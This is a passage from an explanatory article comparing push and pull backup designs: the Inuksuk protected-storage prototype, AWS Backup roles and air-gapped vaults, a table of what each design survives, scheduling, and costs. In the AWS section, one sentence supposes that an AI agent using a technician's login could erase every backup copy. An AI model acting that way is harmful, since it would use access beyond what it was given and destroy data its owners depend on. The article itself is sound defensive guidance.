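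An intruder with root access can stop the copying program or feed it bad files, but can't get the password. To delete a file, a person must select it inside the protected program. Inuksuk can also delete old versions automatically after a certain time or above a certain number. With a limit of 100 versions, an intruder could push out the good ones by forcing 100 updates, so Zhao and Mannan suggest that the program check for such anomalies.

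Inuksuk doesn't try to keep the files secret, and anything changed since the last transfer is still at risk. It also assumes that the intruder has no physical access and that the drive, processor and security chip have no exploitable flaws.

The Inuksuk prototype ran on a single computer, and the paper only sketches a network version. The prototype read large files at about 32 megabytes a second and wrote new ones at about 42. At those speeds, copying the shop's 10-gigabyte export would take roughly nine minutes. Smaller files were much slower, and 50 photos totalling 86 megabytes took 23 seconds. The prototype also used FAT32, an old file system that can't hold a file larger than 4 gigabytes, so the shop would have to split its export. Most organisations would find immutable storage from an established supplier easier to run, but Inuksuk shows that a backup server's administrator doesn't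 have to be able to erase everything.

### Cloud services that read production

Cloud providers offer managed backup services that copy a customer's databases and disks on a schedule. Customers of Amazon's service, AWS Backup, grant it a role, which is a set of permissions it can use in their account. This resembles pull, because the backup system has rights on production and fetches the data itself.

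The role usually allows more than reading. According to AWS's *IAM service roles*, the service uses the role to create, tag and delete resources in the customer's account, and the default role covers restores as well as backups. A customer can create narrower roles instead, such as one that can only back up databases. A separate role for restores would keep restore permissions out of the nightly job.

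An ordinary AWS backup vault is in the customer's own account. AWS's *Backup deletion* explains that someone with the right permissions can delete the copies there by selecting them, typing "delete" and confirming. If the shop's technician has those permissions, an intruder or AI agent using the technician's login can erase the copies as easily as under a plain push, even though production never sent them anywhere.

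The customer can give the vault a policy that denies deletion to everybody. AWS's automated check for such a policy, *backup-recovery-point-manual-deletion-disabled*, tests whether it bans deleting copies, changing how long the vault keeps them, and replacing the policy itself. Without the last ban, an administrator could replace the policy and then delete the copies.

A stronger option is what Amazon calls a logically air-gapped vault. According to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, the backup service owns the account that holds the copies, and a compliance lock always applies. The customer sets a minimum retention period of at least seven days. Other accounts can restore the copies if the customer shares the vault with them, which helps when an intruder controls the original account.

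AWS warns that an intruder with root access to the backup account can still keep the owner from using the copies, even though they remain safely stored. Its remedy is multi-party approval, in which a group of people can authorise access from elsewhere. The customer has to set up the group in advance. Approval still works if the intruder closes the account, but only for a limited period, so the customer has to act promptly.

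The shop could use the same role to back up the same database to either kind of vault. A production administrator might be able to delete every copy in the ordinary vault within minutes, but would have to wait for the retention period to end before deleting those in the air-gapped vault. The direction of the copy is the same in both cases, so direction matters less than which account can delete the backups.

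### What each design survives

The table below compares four designs when an intruder gets root access to production, to the backup system, or to both. It assumes that:

- The machines don't share passwords or administrators, and no store has immutable copies.
- Under push, production encrypts the data with a key that no backup server has.
- Under pull, the backup server has a read-only login to production and stores readable copies.
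- Each store prunes by its own dates, so an intruder can't quickly displace good copies with forged ones.

| Design | Intruder on production | Intruder on the backup system | Intruder on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain push | Copies lost; live and old data leak; production harmed | Copies lost; no readable data leaks; production unharmed | Copies lost; live and old data leak; production harmed |
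| Append-only push | Copies survive; live and old data leak; production harmed | Copies lost; no readable data leaks; production unharmed | Copies lost; live and old data leak; production harmed |
| Pull | Copies survive; only live data leaks; production harmed | Copies lost; live and old data leak; production unharmed | Copies lost; live and old data leak; production harmed |
| Push, then pull | Copies survive in both stores; live and old data leak; production harmed | One store: the other's copies survive. Both stores: copies lost. No readable data leaks; production unharmed | One store: the other's copies survive. Both stores: copies lost. Live and old data leak; production harmed |

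An intruder on production can read and damage the live data under every design. With a plain push, the intruder can also use production's key to delete the backups. An append-only store blocks the deletion but usually still lets production read old backups, unless the key is write-only like Tarsnap's. With pull, production has no credential for the store.

An intruder with root access to a backup server can delete whatever is on its disks, whatever limits the server places on clients. Under push, the copies are encrypted and the server cannot log in to production. Under pull, the intruder gets readable copies and a key to the live data. Commvault's customers faced this danger in 2025. If the pull uses an unrestricted root login, the intruder can also damage production.

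With push followed by pull, an intruder on the office server can delete the office copies but has no login for the house server. An intruder on the house server finds a read-only password for the office server, and the snapshots are encrypted. An intruder who controls production and one of the backup servers can decrypt the old copies with the key from production, but one set of copies still survives.

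The surviving backups may not include recent ones, because an intruder who has controlled the office server for a week could have damaged each of that week's snapshots before the house server fetched it.

BackupAssist compares push and pull by counting the break-ins needed to destroy both the live data and all the backups. The count is one for plain push, two for either append-only push or pull, and three for push followed by pull.

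This count can make extra servers look far more useful than they are. The earlier illustrative odds of a break-in were 2% a year for production and 0.2% for each backup server. If break-ins were independent, plain push would lose everything about once in 50 years, either append-only push or pull once in 25,000 years, and push followed by pull once in 12.5 million years.

Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year that somebody steals the technician's password manager, which contains the logins for all the machines. Under any of the designs, a thief with those logins would destroy everything once in 1,000 years on average. The third machine would then hardly reduce the risk from intruders, though it would still protect against a fire in the office. The shop would get the full benefit if the house server had a different administrator, such as the owner, and the technician had no access to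 its password.

### Laptops, schedules and database exports

Practical constraints also affect the choice between push and pull. The shop's laptops are often asleep at two in the morning, and they may be on a hotel network that the backup server can't reach. Pulling from them would also require each laptop to accept logins from the network. It is much easier for a laptop to push whenever it is awake and online, using a token that can't delete backups.

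Plakar, whose tool supports both directions, also favours push where simplicity matters more than central control. For organisations that need both, its guide suggests that critical systems push frequently while a central server pulls from less critical ones on a schedule. Frequent pushes keep the critical systems' backups recent, but those are also the backups an intruder would most like to destroy, so the credentials used to push them need the strictest limits.

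A central schedule makes it easier to control the load. If 100 servers all push at 2:00, they compete for the same network and disks, so the company has to spread out their start times. A backup server that pulls can work through a list. If each backup takes ten minutes, pulling from one server at a time would take almost 17 hours, but pulling from five at once would take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

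Pushing makes it easier to get a complete database export, because one script on the database server can write the export, check that it succeeded, and then send it. With pull, the export and the transfer usually run on separate schedules. The shop's export starts at 1:30 and the backup server fetches it at 2:00, so if the database grows until the export takes more than half an hour, the backup server will fetch an incomplete file. To prevent this, the export script can write to a temporary name and rename the file only when it is complete, and the backup server can ignore temporary files.

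Monitoring also differs. When a pull fails, the backup server detects the failed connection at once. When a push fails to arrive, the store has to check for missing backups, and a laptop that is switched off for a holiday looks the same as one whose backups an intruder has disabled. The shop could set an alert after one missed night for the database server and after ten days for a laptop.

### What a second store costs

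The second store needs its own disks, updates and administrator. Proxmox's software is free, and optional support started at €520 per server in 2024. The hardware is a small expense for the shop because the 30 copies share most of their data.

Larger companies also have to consider network speed. If 100 servers hold 100 gigabytes each, the first off-site copy is 10 terabytes. At 20 mebibytes per second, the limit in one of Proxmox's examples, the transfer takes about five and a half days. If 1% of the data changes each day, each daily transfer after that takes about 80 minutes.

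Restoring everything over a connection of that speed would take another five and a half days. The local store is worth keeping because it can restore much faster if it survives. If it doesn't, the company could drive the off-site disks to the office, provided the disks aren't the only copy left.

AWS (2025) announced that customers can back up directly to a logically air-gapped vault, which lets them avoid paying for two sets of copies. Previously, they had to create a backup in an ordinary vault and copy it across. For some types of data, the service still makes a temporary snapshot in an ordinary vault and removes it after the transfer. A company that keeps only the air-gapped copies depends on one provider for both its live systems and all its backups. Keeping a copy elsewhere, even one updated only weekly, would protect it from a billing dispute or a mistake by that provider.
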